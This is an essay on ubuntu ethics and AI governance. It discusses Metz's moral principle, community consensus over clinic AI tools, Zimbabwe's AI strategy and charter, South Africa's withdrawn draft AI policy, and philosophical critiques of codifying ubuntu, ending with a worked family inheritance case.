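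The owner of the only minibus to the hospital also objects, because he profits from charging sick passengers double. Wiredu would give those profits little weight. But the owner might be right that the program is unreliable, and the meeting should check whether it is, whatever his motives.

Suppose everyone at the meeting agrees to screen only villagers and to leave out the migrant farm workers, whom nobody invited. The unanimous decision is still wrong under Metz's 2022 principle, because the farm workers have the same capacity for communal relationship as the villagers. Consensus therefore can't replace the principle, because the village needs the principle to decide who must be invited and what those who attend may not agree to.

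If the company insists on keeping the recordings and the nurse won't accept that, the village needs a rule for resolving the deadlock. Going without the program protects everyone's privacy but leaves some cases of tuberculosis undetected. A majority vote might get the village the program, but only by overruling the nurse who has to use it. Metz's principle gives reasons on both sides and doesn't settle which rule to adopt.

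Once the village has rules about who takes part and what happens at deadlock, consensus produces a decision, whereas the principle alone only guided judgement. But nobody can work out the decision in advance, and a second village with the same facts might refuse the program. Justice Ackermann thought such inconsistency intolerable when courts impose death sentences, but it is easier to accept here because each village has chosen for itself.

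### When there is no time to meet

Suppose the clinic also buys a monitor that listens to newborns' breathing at night and has seconds to decide whether to wake the nurse. If it sounds the alarm at a 1 in 100 chance of danger, she will hardly sleep, but if it waits for a 1 in 10 chance, it may miss a baby who needs her.

The village can't meet during the night, but it can agree on a threshold beforehand. Wiredu's distinction helps here because people who favour 1 in 100 and people who favour 1 in 10 could all accept 1 in 30 without believing it is the best setting. Sipho's neighbours could choose a weight for family ties in the same way. This has an advantage over averaging their answers, because each neighbour would have accepted the result.

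The monitor still applies a numerical threshold, though, and the agreement covers only the situations people thought of. If two babies need oxygen and the clinic has one cylinder, the nurse can't use the threshold to decide whom to treat first. The village can discuss the case and add a rule the following week, but she has to choose before then.

A developer might try to close this gap with a model that simulates the village meeting and acts on the agreement it predicts. Even if the predictions were accurate, the villagers wouldn't have shared power over the decision, and sharing power was Metz's first reason for valuing consensus. The model could also draw the wrong conclusions from past meetings. If its training data included the meeting about the recordings, it would probably count the woman with HIV among those who agreed.

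## What does ubuntu do in AI policy and governance proposals?

A village can agree on the settings of its own breathing monitor, but making a bank in the capital explain why software refused someone a loan takes law, or at least a policy that officials follow. Several scholars have proposed ubuntu as a basis for such policies, and Zimbabwe's government has written it into a national AI strategy. To test how much the word matters in such a text, one can remove it and see whether anyone's rights, duties or powers change.

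### What scholars propose

Sabelo Mhlambi made an early and influential proposal in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He takes ubuntu to mean that each person's personhood is bound up with the personhood of others, and contrasts this with a Western view that rationality makes someone a person. According to *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022), he argues that AI rests on this idea of rationality, which excludes people who don't meet its standard.

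Mhlambi objects that marginalised people have little part in designing automated decision systems and often have no adequate recourse when those systems harm them. Two measures follow from this objection, which are to include them in design and testing and to give them a way to challenge decisions. Someone who cared only about individual rights could support both. Ubuntu mainly adds a reason for them, since on this view a company that shuts people out also damages the humanity of those inside it.

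In *Decolonizing AI Ethics* (2023), Mhlambi and Simona Tiribelli focus more narrowly on autonomy. They argue that AI ethics guidelines treat it as an individual's rational self-determination, and so miss many harms connected with colonialism. They propose a relational conception of autonomy that draws on ubuntu and other moral philosophy. Gwagwa and his co-authors quote a similar conception from the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe, in which a community helps or guides someone to choose freely what she needs for her own plan of life.

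This could change a rule about consent. Suppose a health app asks a woman to share her records. On the individual conception, her consent is valid if she understood the request and nobody forced her. On the relational conception, it also matters whether she had time to talk to her family and whether refusing would cut her off from the only clinic. A regulator could require the app's makers to give her that time and an alternative if she refuses. But her family's guidance can turn into pressure, such as when her husband wants the records shared and she doesn't. Ikuenobe would have to answer that she must still choose freely, so when the family disagrees, the relational conception needs much the same protection for her choice as the individual one.

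Dorine van Norren (2023), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, examines a study that a UNESCO advisory commission produced before UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. She understands ubuntu as starting from collective morals, and thinks it fits imperfectly with the study's starting points, which include individual human rights. Her analysis has the clearest practical consequences for privacy, where she thinks ubuntu favours openness within the group and stronger protection for the group as a whole.

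A law built on that idea would differ from most data protection law. A clan could object when a company used one member's genome to infer that the others were likely to develop a disease. But the law could also leave some people worse off. The woman with HIV at the village clinic was worried about her neighbours, and openness within the group would expose her diagnosis to them.

Gwagwa and colleagues have the broadest aim, to include Africans in debates about AI and in its benefits. They take ubuntu to mean seeing one's own humanity in the humanity of others, and associate it with generosity, hospitality, compassion and friendliness. They set it against utilitarianism, an individualist idea of autonomy, and the dominance of rich countries in writing AI guidelines. Their most concrete demand is to ask Africans explicitly how and on what terms they want to be included. They also want guidelines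 for including historically marginalised populations whose resources the industry relies on, such as the Congolese whose cobalt goes into computer hardware.

Gwagwa and colleagues cite a survey of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found that the guidelines converge on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differ on what these mean and how to implement them. Gwagwa and colleagues think ubuntu can help resolve these differences, but it is hard to see how, at least in the form they give it. They compare ubuntu to the Golden Rule, which Metz calls indeterminate when someone has to bear a burden. For example, a mining company and a mining town can both accept the rule and still disagree about what share of the profits the town should get.

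They also reject the objection that Africa is too varied to have one set of values, and blame a "neoliberal divisive agenda" for fragmenting African philosophers. But some evidence supports the objection, such as the split between Zambians and Namibians over individual freedom in the survey by Amugongo and colleagues.

### Zimbabwe's strategy

Zimbabwe's president launched the country's National AI Strategy for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. When the cabinet approved the strategy in October 2025, The Herald's *Cabinet approves National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* described one of its aims as "instilling local values and philosophies such as Unhu/Ubuntu". "Unhu" is a variant of *hunhu*, the Shona cognate of *ubuntu*.

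The strategy has three main objectives, according to an analysis by the media-freedom organisation MISA Zimbabwe, which appeared as The Standard's *Implications of Zim’s National AI Strategy on freedom of expression*. The government wants to use AI in important industries and public services, to control its own data and systems, and to ground AI development in "Ubuntu principles" and the country's heritage-based model of education. Eight guiding principles follow:

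- human-centric and ethical AI
- transparency and data sovereignty
- safety and data security
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- availability and accessibility
- collaboration and cooperation
- innovation and co-creation
- a local-first approach focused on development

None of them names ubuntu. Collaboration and inclusivity fit it well enough, but they would fit most other ethical outlooks too.

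The institutions that carry out AI policy don't seem to depend on ubuntu either. The OECD AI policy database's entry *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) includes "the Ubuntu philosophy" among the strategy's aims, then describes a National AI Council, an implementation office, technical working groups and a monitoring framework without mentioning it again. The entry for neighbouring Zambia also describes a national council, working groups and a monitoring framework, and lists fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, inclusivity and sustainable development as the country's ethical principles. Short entries can hide real differences between countries, but this is still decent evidence that a government can arrive at the same institutions without ubuntu.

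The strategy's planned regulatory framework is a partial exception, because it would require developers to design AI systems that promote social cohesion, shared humanity and collective well-being. This duty would recognisably reflect ubuntu, but developers would find it hard to apply. For example, a lending model that favoured applicants with relatives in the village might increase cohesion among established families while shutting out newcomers.

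For now, ubuntu isn't a legal duty in Zimbabwe. In *Strategy without statute*, the Zimbabwean law graduate Tashinga Magaya points out that under the constitution, Parliament and the president make law together, and a strategy approved by the cabinet binds no private party. Magaya explains that citizens can't sue under the strategy and regulators can't fine anyone for ignoring it. No Act of Parliament backs the committee that the strategy proposes as the AI regulator.

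Edrine Wanyama, writing for the African digital-rights organisation CIPESA, compares Zimbabwe's AI strategy with the African Union's 2024 Continental AI Strategy. He finds that the two agree on coordinated governance, digital sovereignty and the use of AI for development. He mentions ubuntu as one of the stated foundations of Zimbabwe's approach but does not use it in the comparison. He also reports that Zimbabwe scored zero in a 2024 index of responsible AI governance. That score predates the strategy, so it can't show whether the strategy works.

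UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021), which Zimbabwe's strategy cites, expresses much of what people mean by the ubuntu maxim without using the word. Its passage on peaceful and interconnected societies states that "every human belongs to a greater whole", which thrives when its parts can thrive. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so this too is a stated value rather than a duty.

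### The charter of November 2026

Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a National AI Charter in November 2026 to put the strategy into practice. According to Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*, the charter contains ethical rules, oversight mechanisms and a complaints process. The information minister, Zhemu Soda, said it introduces binding commitments to keep AI human-centric, transparent and inclusive. Those terms closely match the strategy's eight principles. The announcements don't show whether the charter itself mentions ubuntu or *hunhu*.

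"Binding" probably means binding on the government. By Magaya's reasoning about the strategy, the cabinet can instruct its own ministries but can't impose new duties on a private bank without a statute. *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in December the government ordered every ministry and agency to appoint an AI liaison officer and draw up an implementation plan.

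The charter's complaints process could matter more than any mention of ubuntu. Suppose software removes a widow from a list for food aid. She needs to be able to complain to a named officer who has the power to put her back. If the officer can only forward her letter, a passage in the charter about shared humanity wouldn't make up for that.

### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa, where judges have done the most to develop ubuntu in law, still has no national AI policy, though its cabinet approved a draft in March 2026. *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the draft's five pillars as skills capacity, responsible governance, ethical and inclusive AI, cultural preservation and human-centred deployment. The government's news agency said the draft also included principles of "intergenerational equity", meaning that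 innovation should serve both present and future generations. Ubuntu would fit most naturally under cultural preservation or human-centred deployment, but neither heading requires a regulator to act on ubuntu.

The government published the draft for comment on 10 April. Two weeks later, News24 journalists reported that it cited academic work that did not exist, apparently because someone had used AI to produce the references. According to Magaya, at least six of the 67 references were fake. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). A notice in the government gazette made the withdrawal official on 12 June (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). The headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We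 Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, comes from Malatsi's later explanation of how it happened.

*South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027. The public can comment only after that, so South Africans won't know for some time what place, if any, ubuntu will have in the final policy.

Although the invented references had nothing to do with ubuntu itself, they are a particular problem for any policy that appeals to a tradition. Readers need to be able to check whether a claim about what African communities value comes from research. Magaya notes that Zimbabwe hasn't published a reference list for its strategy, and recommends that it publish one with an account of how officials verified it. Publishing both would take little work.

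South Africans have some protection in the meantime. Magaya lists the Protection of Personal Information Act, which limits purely automated decisions, and the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, which entitles people to reasons and fair procedure when officials make decisions about them. She also mentions King IV, a code of corporate governance that makes boards responsible for overseeing technology. King IV invokes ubuntu in its introductory discussion of how companies and society depend on each other, but its principle about technology is separate and would be just as clear without that discussion.

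The table classifies the main passages.

| Text | Relevant wording or content | What kind of provision is it? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Every human "belongs to a greater whole" | Stated value, without the word "ubuntu" |
| Zimbabwe's strategy: objectives | "Ubuntu principles" | Statement of aims, similar to a preamble |
| Zimbabwe's strategy: guiding principles | Human-centric, transparent and inclusive AI | Stated principles, none naming ubuntu |
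| Zimbabwe's planned regulatory framework | Social cohesion, shared humanity and collective well-being | Legal duty, if Parliament enacts it |
| Zimbabwe's charter | Oversight and a complaints process | Working mechanism, with no established link to ubuntu |
| King IV | Companies and society depend on each other | Preamble to a code of governance |

### "What is the Ubuntu remedy?"

Magaya asks this about a credit-scoring model that denies someone a loan in Bulawayo. She suggests a right to an explanation, a right to human review, community participation in designing the model, or all three. The strategy provides none of them. To challenge the refusal, the applicant has to rely on Zimbabwe's Cyber and Data Protection Act of 2021.

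Magaya wants Zimbabwe's Parliament to create rights to notice, explanation and human review, expressed in the language of ubuntu instead of copied from European law. The data protection laws of the European Union and South Africa already restrict purely automated decisions, but critics say that both have gaps. South African scholars complain that their country's law doesn't clearly entitle people to be told when a machine has made a decision about them. A Zimbabwean right to notice would therefore be a real improvement, with or without the language of ubuntu. Legislators could support it on the ground that people can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

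A remedy could also draw more on ubuntu. Suppose the bank's model lowered the applicant's score because two of her cousins had defaulted. A standard explanation would list the cousins' debts as a factor. On Metz's account, the bank should treat her as someone to cooperate with, which suggests that an officer should meet her, hear what the model missed, and tell her what would change the decision. *Strategy Without Statute*, a shorter version of Magaya's argument in African Law Matters, proposes a rule that would help. Every institution that uses AI would have to identify the people responsible for explaining its decisions.

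The cousins also have a stake in this, because the bank used their histories against a relative. Parliament could let the whole family challenge the use of kinship data together. If the bank refused the loan by mistake and the applicant missed a planting season as a result, the kind of restorative justice that the Truth and Reconciliation Commission associated with ubuntu would require more than correcting her score. The bank might also owe her an apology and a loan on better terms.

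These are only possibilities, and others who start from ubuntu might draft something different. The outcome of community participation is especially uncertain, because a community might want the bank to use kinship data if most of its members came from families that repaid their debts. Still, a drafter who thought only about individual applicants would be less likely to give families the right to challenge a model together.

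### Is ubuntu a buzzword?

Much of ubuntu's use in Zimbabwean policy so far supports the charge. In Business Times' *Govt unveils national AI strategy*, a minister refers to "the Ubuntu citizen-centric philosophy", a phrase that could describe any government's plans for better public services. In The Herald's *New AI strategy positions Zimbabwe for innovation, sovereignty and Vision 2030*, a speaker says the approach is "guided by Ubuntu" and then explains that technology must enhance dignity, strengthen communities and advance shared prosperity, which are aims few governments would openly reject.

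Kelebone Khabo's opinion piece *Digital Ubuntu* is more interesting because its proposals are good and specific. Khabo argues that the strategy lacks detailed plans for collecting data in 14 of Zimbabwe's 16 official languages. He wants universities to record speakers of languages such as Tonga and Kalanga, and device makers to support the necessary characters and keyboards. He also suggests training models on larger related languages first, after which as little as 500 hours of good local audio might be enough. None of these proposals depends on ubuntu. One could argue that a community leaves its smaller groups out of its "we" when it builds tools that only the larger ones can use, but Khabo doesn't.

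Striking out the word is an imperfect test, though. A drafter might start from ubuntu and write that families may challenge a lending model together, without mentioning ubuntu in the clause. Deleting the word from the preamble would then change nothing, even though the idea had shaped the law. A better test is whether someone who started from individual rights would have written the same provision. That person would probably have written Zimbabwe's eight principles, which closely resemble other countries' lists, but probably not van Norren's group privacy.

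Scholars can also make ubuntu more specific by criticising some versions of it. The Afrika Techno Policy post that criticises writers for using ubuntu as a slogan praises a feminist reworking of it. The feminist writers argue that patriarchal readings of ubuntu can reproduce the marginalisation of women, and that African women bear a disproportionate share of the social and environmental harms of AI, including those from mining and electronic waste. A government that accepted this would have a reason to find out who lives beside a mine or a waste dump before it approved a data centre. If it appealed only to harmony, it might discourage the women who live there from objecting.

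### A use for broad wording

Vague wording can be useful in politics because it lets people agree on a direction before they agree on the details. The negotiators who put ubuntu into South Africa's interim constitution could leave judges to decide what it implied for the death penalty. The judges had to publish their reasons, which lawyers have argued about ever since.

Nobody can yet bring a case under Zimbabwe's AI strategy. If Parliament passes an AI law that names ubuntu, even just in the preamble, courts could use the word to interpret unclear provisions. For example, they might use it to decide whether "a person affected by a decision" includes the applicant's cousins, which could change who has rights under the law.

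Gwagwa and colleagues also count the word's symbolic value in its favour. They accept that relational ethics isn't unique to Africa, but think that relying on an African value would help to include Africans in discussions that others have dominated. This seems a fair reason to use the word, as long as it does lead to inclusion. They also warn that companies may use high-level ethical principles to avoid regulation, and that such principles can conceal deep disagreements. A company could use ubuntu this way, quoting the maxim in its annual report while keeping all the profits from its African data.

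Governments can also misuse broad wording. The Standard's analysis objects that the strategy leaves "national sovereignty" and "national interest" undefined, and that officials have used similar language to justify interfering with free expression. The strategy also proposes a National Reality Check Platform, which would use AI to verify claims in the media and government communications, but it doesn't specify who would run the platform or what criteria it would use. Zimbabwe already has a law against "false data messages", and the authorities have used it against journalists.

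A duty to promote social cohesion would carry the same risk, though MISA Zimbabwe doesn't make this complaint about ubuntu. Suppose a journalist reports that a ministry's software has been dropping widows from its food lists, and an official has the story flagged as a threat to cohesion. Metz's 2022 principle would support the journalist, because she is trying to help the widows and the official is suppressing her work to protect the ministry. But if the law requires cohesion and lets the ministry define it, the official can choose a definition that requires loyal citizens to keep quiet. Parliament could prevent much of this by stating in the law that the duty never restricts criticism of the government, and by letting independent courts settle disputes about its meaning.

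## Does turning ubuntu into a theory distort it?

Most people who know ubuntu learned it at home, from relatives who never defined it. Metz derives a single principle from many African moral judgements. His critics object that nobody can codify a living practice, that the result is no longer African, that it separates ethics from the beliefs that support it, and that comparing traditions as rival theories is a poor way to learn from them. These objections are easy to confuse, but answering one may not answer the others.

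### Can anyone codify a practice?

Ramose (2007), in *But Hans Kelsen was not born in Africa*, compares Metz's project with that of the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen. For Kelsen, a parking fine is valid because a by-law authorises it, the by-law is valid because a statute authorises it, and so on up to the constitution. Nothing higher authorises the constitution, so lawyers must presuppose a basic norm, or *Grundnorm*, that people ought to obey it. Ramose thinks African ethics needs no such foundation. He argues that Wiredu and the Congolese theologian Bénézet Bujo both analyse African morals systematically and critically, and implicitly reject the search for a basic norm as un-African.

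The charge of distortion is most persuasive when we consider how skilled people act. A woman who is good at settling her neighbours' quarrels knows when to make a joke and when to send everyone home to sleep. If someone asked for her rule, she might quote a proverb that would fit the opposite decision just as well. *Ubuntu and the concept of cosmopolitanism* explains that Ramose also describes human beings as always in a process of becoming, which a fixed principle seems to match poorly. Ramose accused Metz of seeking "immutability, essentiality and eternity", and of addressing "a cadaverous caricature of ubuntu".

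South African law provides some evidence for this worry. Officials under white rule recorded a customary rule that property passes to the senior male heir, and magistrates kept applying the written version after some families had begun to share property in other ways. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in *Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha* (2004) because it discriminated unfairly against women and against children born outside marriage. More recently, two legal scholars, Radebe and Phooko, tried to give ubuntu enough content to solve legal problems. Kroeze argues in *Once More uBuntu* (2020) that they largely fail, partly because some of their rules are social or moral ones that courts can't enforce.

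Metz answers that looking for one principle doesn't commit him to a permanent one. He wants to capture recurrent tendencies, and he accepts that this may take a handful of principles, but he thinks we could be confident that it does only after searching very hard for a single one. This is a good answer, and it also shows where the comparison with Kelsen fails. Metz tests his principle against particular judgements, whereas lawyers don't test the Grundnorm by asking whether particular parking fines seem fair. He changed the principle when Wood showed him that it permitted too much.

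The search for principles isn't obviously foreign to African thought either. Ramose cites Wiredu against Metz, but Metz points out that Wiredu calls sympathetic impartiality "the first principle of all morals". Omotoso (2025) says African ethics has focused on "deciding general principles" for applying words such as "good", "bad" and "duty". Bujo gives Ramose better support, writing that when black Africans establish norms, they admit contributions that "cannot be justified in terms of reason alone".

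Ramose isn't opposed to theory as such, so his quarrel with Metz is largely about how to arrive at one. *Ubuntu Beyond the Canon* (Graness, 2026) reports an interview in which Ramose complains that South Africa's leaders reduced ubuntu to a list of generic virtues during the transition from apartheid, when it could have been a substantive framework for law and politics. *Better see than look at Ramose* (Ramose, 2022) even writes the philosophical concept as "ubu-ntu" to distinguish it from the everyday word.

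Ramose himself starts from the etymology of "ubuntu". This seems a weak basis for an ethic, since a word's origin doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. He made a more promising suggestion to Graness, that philosophers rely too much on texts and libraries, and should listen to vernacular radio programmes, study burial customs, and consider why people distinguish a "house" from a "home". Metz took most of his evidence from written works and from people at universities. A radio discussion about who should bury a man with two families might well raise considerations that are missing from Metz's twelve judgements.

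Still, a practice can have a principle that its practitioners can't state. Fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that few of them could write down, and they don't speak differently once a linguist describes those rules. The harm in the inheritance cases came when officials replaced the practice with their description of it. Metz's principle could do similar harm if people used it instead of their own skill, but stating the principle doesn't require anyone to use it that way.

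### What do speakers mean by "ubuntu"?

Someone who says Metz distorts ubuntu needs an undistorted version to compare with his. Gade, who traced the written history of the word, also studied how South Africans of African descent explain it. In a 2012 article, he sorted their answers into two groups. Some define ubuntu as a moral quality of a person, and others as something like a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview, according to which persons are interconnected.

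Gade found a more serious disagreement about who counts as a person. Some people include every human being. Others include only those who are black, only those whom a community has incorporated into personhood, or only those who behave in a morally acceptable way.

These findings make it hard for Metz to claim that he has found what "ubuntu" means. People in the first group use the word for a virtue, not for a rule about right action. Since he gives equal dignity to everyone with the capacity for communal relationship, he also contradicts anyone who reserves personhood for black people. He admits that he has to choose among the ways people use the word. Excluding the racial restriction is plainly the right choice, but it is a moral choice that he couldn't have derived from usage.

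Metz's critics have a similar problem, because a theory that misrepresents what one speaker means by ubuntu may fit what another means. *Relational normative thought* separates three uses of ubuntu: a worldview and practice that people ascribe to African societies, a political discourse that began in the liberation struggles in Zimbabwe and South Africa, and a concept in philosophical debate. Metz contributes mainly to the third, so even if an anthropologist showed that no villagers reason as he does, that would not show that his principle is false.

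People who define ubuntu differently may still agree about who has it. They may all say, for example, that a neighbour who took in three orphans has it, which is perhaps what Mokgoro meant by recognising it on sight. Researchers could learn more by asking people about such cases than by asking them for definitions. If people agreed about the cases, Metz would have better data, and his critics would have a clearer standard for judging whether his theory distorts ubuntu.

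Even the claim that ubuntu is a living practice is disputed. Ramose told Graness that people still live by it, particularly in rural and communal settings. Matolino (2015) argues in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* that Africans should give it up, both as a way of life and as an ethical theory, because it no longer suits modern conditions. If Matolino is right, a theory of ubuntu can do little damage to the practice, but there is also much less reason to develop one.

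### Is the theory still African?

Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, accuses Metz of cultural imperialism. He starts from W. E. B. Du Bois's 1903 remark that black Americans had the sense of "always looking at one's self through the eyes of others". Etieyibo thinks a philosopher can view African thought through Western eyes without meaning to belittle it, by adjusting it to a Western standard before presenting it as respectable. He calls Metz a "Western universalist", someone who considers a Western paradigm superior and judges other cultures by it.

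Etieyibo says the charge would be unwarranted if Metz had not limited what people may do to an individual for the sake of harmony. Metz added this limit to rule out killing the patient whose organs could save three others. Etieyibo builds on Oyowe's objection that the theory veers towards liberalism, and suggests that Metz added the limit because Western liberals find collectivism embarrassing. He doesn't deny that rights matter, but he thinks that if people who live by ubuntu put the community first, philosophers should report this honestly: "then let it be collectivist". He compares Metz's version to an interpretation of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas that leaves out God.

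In 2025, Metz replied to a later essay in which Etieyibo repeated the charge and objected to making African morality "less African". Metz thinks every long-standing moral tradition probably has gaps that others could fill. He has also argued that the West should become "less Western" by adopting communal practices. Since the influence runs both ways, he thinks it is unfair to call this "imperialism", which suggests one side imposing its will on another.

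This defends his right to revise the tradition, but the comparison with Aquinas raises the separate question of how far someone can revise a view before the old name stops fitting. An atheist may be right to remove God from Aquinas's theology, but shouldn't then present the result as what Aquinas taught.

To show that Metz has gone that far, Etieyibo would need evidence that people who live by ubuntu would let the doctor kill the patient. He says only that "maybe" ubuntu puts the community first. There is some evidence against him. *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics* (Andanda and Düwell, 2024) quotes Justice Langa's opinion in *Makwanyane*, in which ubuntu entitles every person to "unconditional respect, dignity, value and acceptance" from the community. Etieyibo accepts that Africans can be Western universalists too, so he could reply that Langa was also interpreting ubuntu as a liberal.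 But then he would need something besides an African's conclusion that individuals should be protected to tell whether she is deferring to the West or stating her own morality.

The philosopher Lucy Allais makes a more precise objection that doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. Metz acknowledged in 2007 that Allais, a former colleague, had reminded him that plenty of Africans reason analytically, so the method may not be "Western" at all. She has since written two critical articles, *Humanness and Harmony* (2022) and *Relations, communing, and intuitions* (2025). The first separates his account of what ubuntu is from his claim that it explains what makes every act right or wrong. She thinks he gives ubuntu clear content and makes it plausible that it is an important value. But she finds a theory based on this single value implausible, and not African in any significant sense.

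Metz calls something "African" if it is "salient in", or prominent in, the continent's traditions. It need not be essential or unique to them, or a complete account of them. In 2007 he argued by analogy that if Western scientists proved that a South African plant could heal people, it would still make sense to call the treatment South African.

The analogy works better against Ramose's complaint about method than against Allais's objection. Suppose healers had always prescribed the plant together with three others. Scientists could prove that it works in that mixture without showing that it works alone, and a pill containing only that plant would be a new treatment made from a local ingredient. Metz's theory seems to be in a similar position. Identity and solidarity are salient values in African thought, but the claim that they explain all of morality may not be.

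### Ancestors and the ground of value

Mofolo lists eight features of an authentic African moral theory. Metz's theory has most of them, including an emphasis on relationships, but it lacks religion and metaphysics (an account of what ultimately exists). In much traditional thought, ancestors give moral guidance, and people who disobey them risk sickness or drought until they repent and make a sacrifice. Among the Shona, someone whose totem is the goat must not eat or even ridicule goats. On these views, morality covers relations with the dead and with other species as well as with living people.

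Metz leaves belief in ancestors out of his theory because such claims are "highly contestable" and he wants an ethic that a multicultural audience could accept. He can't exclude it for lack of salience, since it is surely as salient in African traditions as friendliness is. Mofolo largely accepts Metz's reason. He says that including religion and metaphysics would make the theory more distinctively African but would do little to make it easier to defend elsewhere. Including them could be plausible if the audience were limited to Africans. This seems fair, and it means that a theory for a village whose members all honour their ancestors could properly differ from one for an international ethics committee.

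Metz holds that "nothing moral can follow from anything merely metaphysical". For example, the fact that people depend on their communities doesn't by itself show what they owe those communities. But Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that he relies on metaphysics when he derives people's moral status from their capacity for communal relationship, a property he thinks confers value. She asks whether he objects to metaphysical foundations in general or only to African ones, and suggests that philosophers should approach African accounts of what exists as openly as Western ones.

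Metz could answer that his premises already include a moral claim, namely that this capacity confers dignity, which he accepts because it fits our considered judgements. He therefore doesn't deduce dignity from the bare fact that people have the capacity. This answer avoids the inconsistency, but believers in ancestors could argue the same way. They could propose that ancestors have moral status, and support this with the widespread judgement that it is wrong to ignore a dead parent's wishes.

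Metz would then have to argue that beliefs about the dead should be excluded because they are contested. Hardly anyone doubts that human beings can make friends, while many people doubt that the dead can be angry. But utilitarians reject his claim that the capacity for friendship gives us a superlative worth, and he keeps it anyway. He needs to explain why disagreement about what exists should exclude a view when disagreement about what has value does not.

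Metz may also be wrong to assume that ancestors have to be supernatural. In *Menkiti's Moral Man*, Oyowe treats them as "soft persons" whose existence depends on minds, an account that Flikschuh calls sophisticated in *Ancestral Existence and the Mind's Afterlife*. A company is roughly similar, since it exists only because people treat it as existing but can still own land. Andanda and Düwell also note that philosophers can analyse the social function of something imperceptible. On such an account, an atheist could accept that a family's ancestors have a place in its decisions. This wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the ancestors literally send droughts, but it would let Metz include more of the tradition than he does.

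### Rival theories or common ground?

Andanda and Düwell object to setting the theories against each other. They think the comparison is uneven because Kant was one philosopher with a body of texts, while theories of ubuntu are recent reconstructions from mostly unwritten sources, partly in response to ideas from elsewhere. They also doubt that Kant was an individualist in the sense Metz's argument requires. Kant starts from capacities that all people share, and a society whose members recognise one another's rights is already a kind of community.

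They would prefer to start from the human condition. People everywhere are vulnerable, depend on one another and have to make sense of their lives, so their moral thinking probably overlaps a lot. Practical decisions also tend to involve people from several professions and cultures. Suppose a hospital committee includes a Kantian, a Catholic and a traditional healer. They may quickly agree that researchers must explain a drug trial to patients, and to any relatives the patients want present. If they first had to agree on whose theory gives the best reason, they might delay the trial for years.

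Metz welcomes this work but denies that it is the only proper kind. Besides complaining that the Golden Rule settles too little, he objects that basing ethics on our shared nature assumes, without argument, that people who want to change that nature through biotechnology are wrong. He is right that there can be more than one method, but this leaves open how the two methods are connected.

Metz had described a connection in 2007, while replying to Wood. He used a thought experiment by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about a planet just like ours, except that its inhabitants use the word "morality" for something else. If they argued with us about morality, we would be talking about different things. Metz wondered whether the same might be true of Africans and Westerners, with one group referring to communal relationships and the other to respect for individual agency. Their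 differences would then give neither group any reason to doubt its own views.

Metz didn't claim that this is the case, only that widespread agreement would be good evidence that both groups are talking about the same thing, and that the remaining differences would then be worth learning from. This answers Andanda and Düwell better than his 2025 reply did, but it concedes a lot to them, because he needs the common ground they are looking for before his comparisons can teach anyone much.

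### A house in Durban

A family dispute gives a concrete example of what a theory might lose. Suppose a widow dies without a will in a township outside Durban, leaving a four-roomed house and some savings. Her eldest son, Themba, lives in Johannesburg and paid for the new roof. He wants to sell the house and divide the money. His sister, Lindiwe, gave up her job to nurse their mother for six years and lives in the house with her two children. Their brother, Bongani, who drinks, sleeps in the back room. The family has always held its ancestral ceremonies in the yard.

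South African law would normally give each child a third. Lindiwe can't afford to buy out her brothers, so she would probably have to leave.

The family asks four elders to help instead. They meet on three Sundays, and everyone speaks. They learn that Themba is angry mainly because a neighbour, not his sister, told him that their mother was dying. Lindiwe says she was too exhausted to phone, and apologises. An aunt says the house is also a home that any of them can return to. They agree not to sell it. Lindiwe will live there and maintain it, Bongani will keep his room, and Themba will have the savings.

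Metz's principle could have guided some of this, as the table shows. Its last column gives inferences from his 2022 formula.

| Question | Elders' discussion | Metz's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Does a daughter's claim count equally? | Depends on the elders | Yes, because she has the same capacity as her brothers |
| Does six years of nursing outweigh a new roof? | They decide after hearing how each came about | Both matter, but it includes no rule for comparing them |
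| May Themba force a sale? | No, because the house is the family's home | Probably not, if Lindiwe's children would have nowhere to live |
| Does Bongani keep a room? | Yes, because he is family and they know his habits | He has a claim to help, but not necessarily to this room |
| Do the ancestors have a claim? | Yes, if the family believes they do | Only through what the ceremonies mean to living people |

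Suppose a mediator had used the principle to work out the same terms and posted them to all three children. Lindiwe would still have her home. But Themba would not have heard her apology, and might have taken the savings and never visited again. Metz can fairly say that this mediator misunderstood the theory, because deciding together is part of what it means to share an identity. A mediator who applied it well would have sent the family back to its Sunday meetings.

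He has no such answer about the ancestors. Suppose an uncle opposes the sale because his dead brother would be angry. If the mediator counts only the uncle's distress, she has replaced his reason, since he was speaking on his brother's behalf. Her version would still be useful if Bongani had joined a church that forbids the ceremonies. He and his uncle could discuss what the yard means to the family, but they would get nowhere discussing what the dead man wants.

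The elders could also judge badly. One of them might say that the house must go to a son because Lindiwe may marry into another family, and the others might defer to him. The law has protected shares like hers since the *Bhe* case, but she might prefer losing the house to suing her uncles. In the meeting, she could use the principle to argue that she is as capable of communal relationship as her brothers, so her claim can't count for less.

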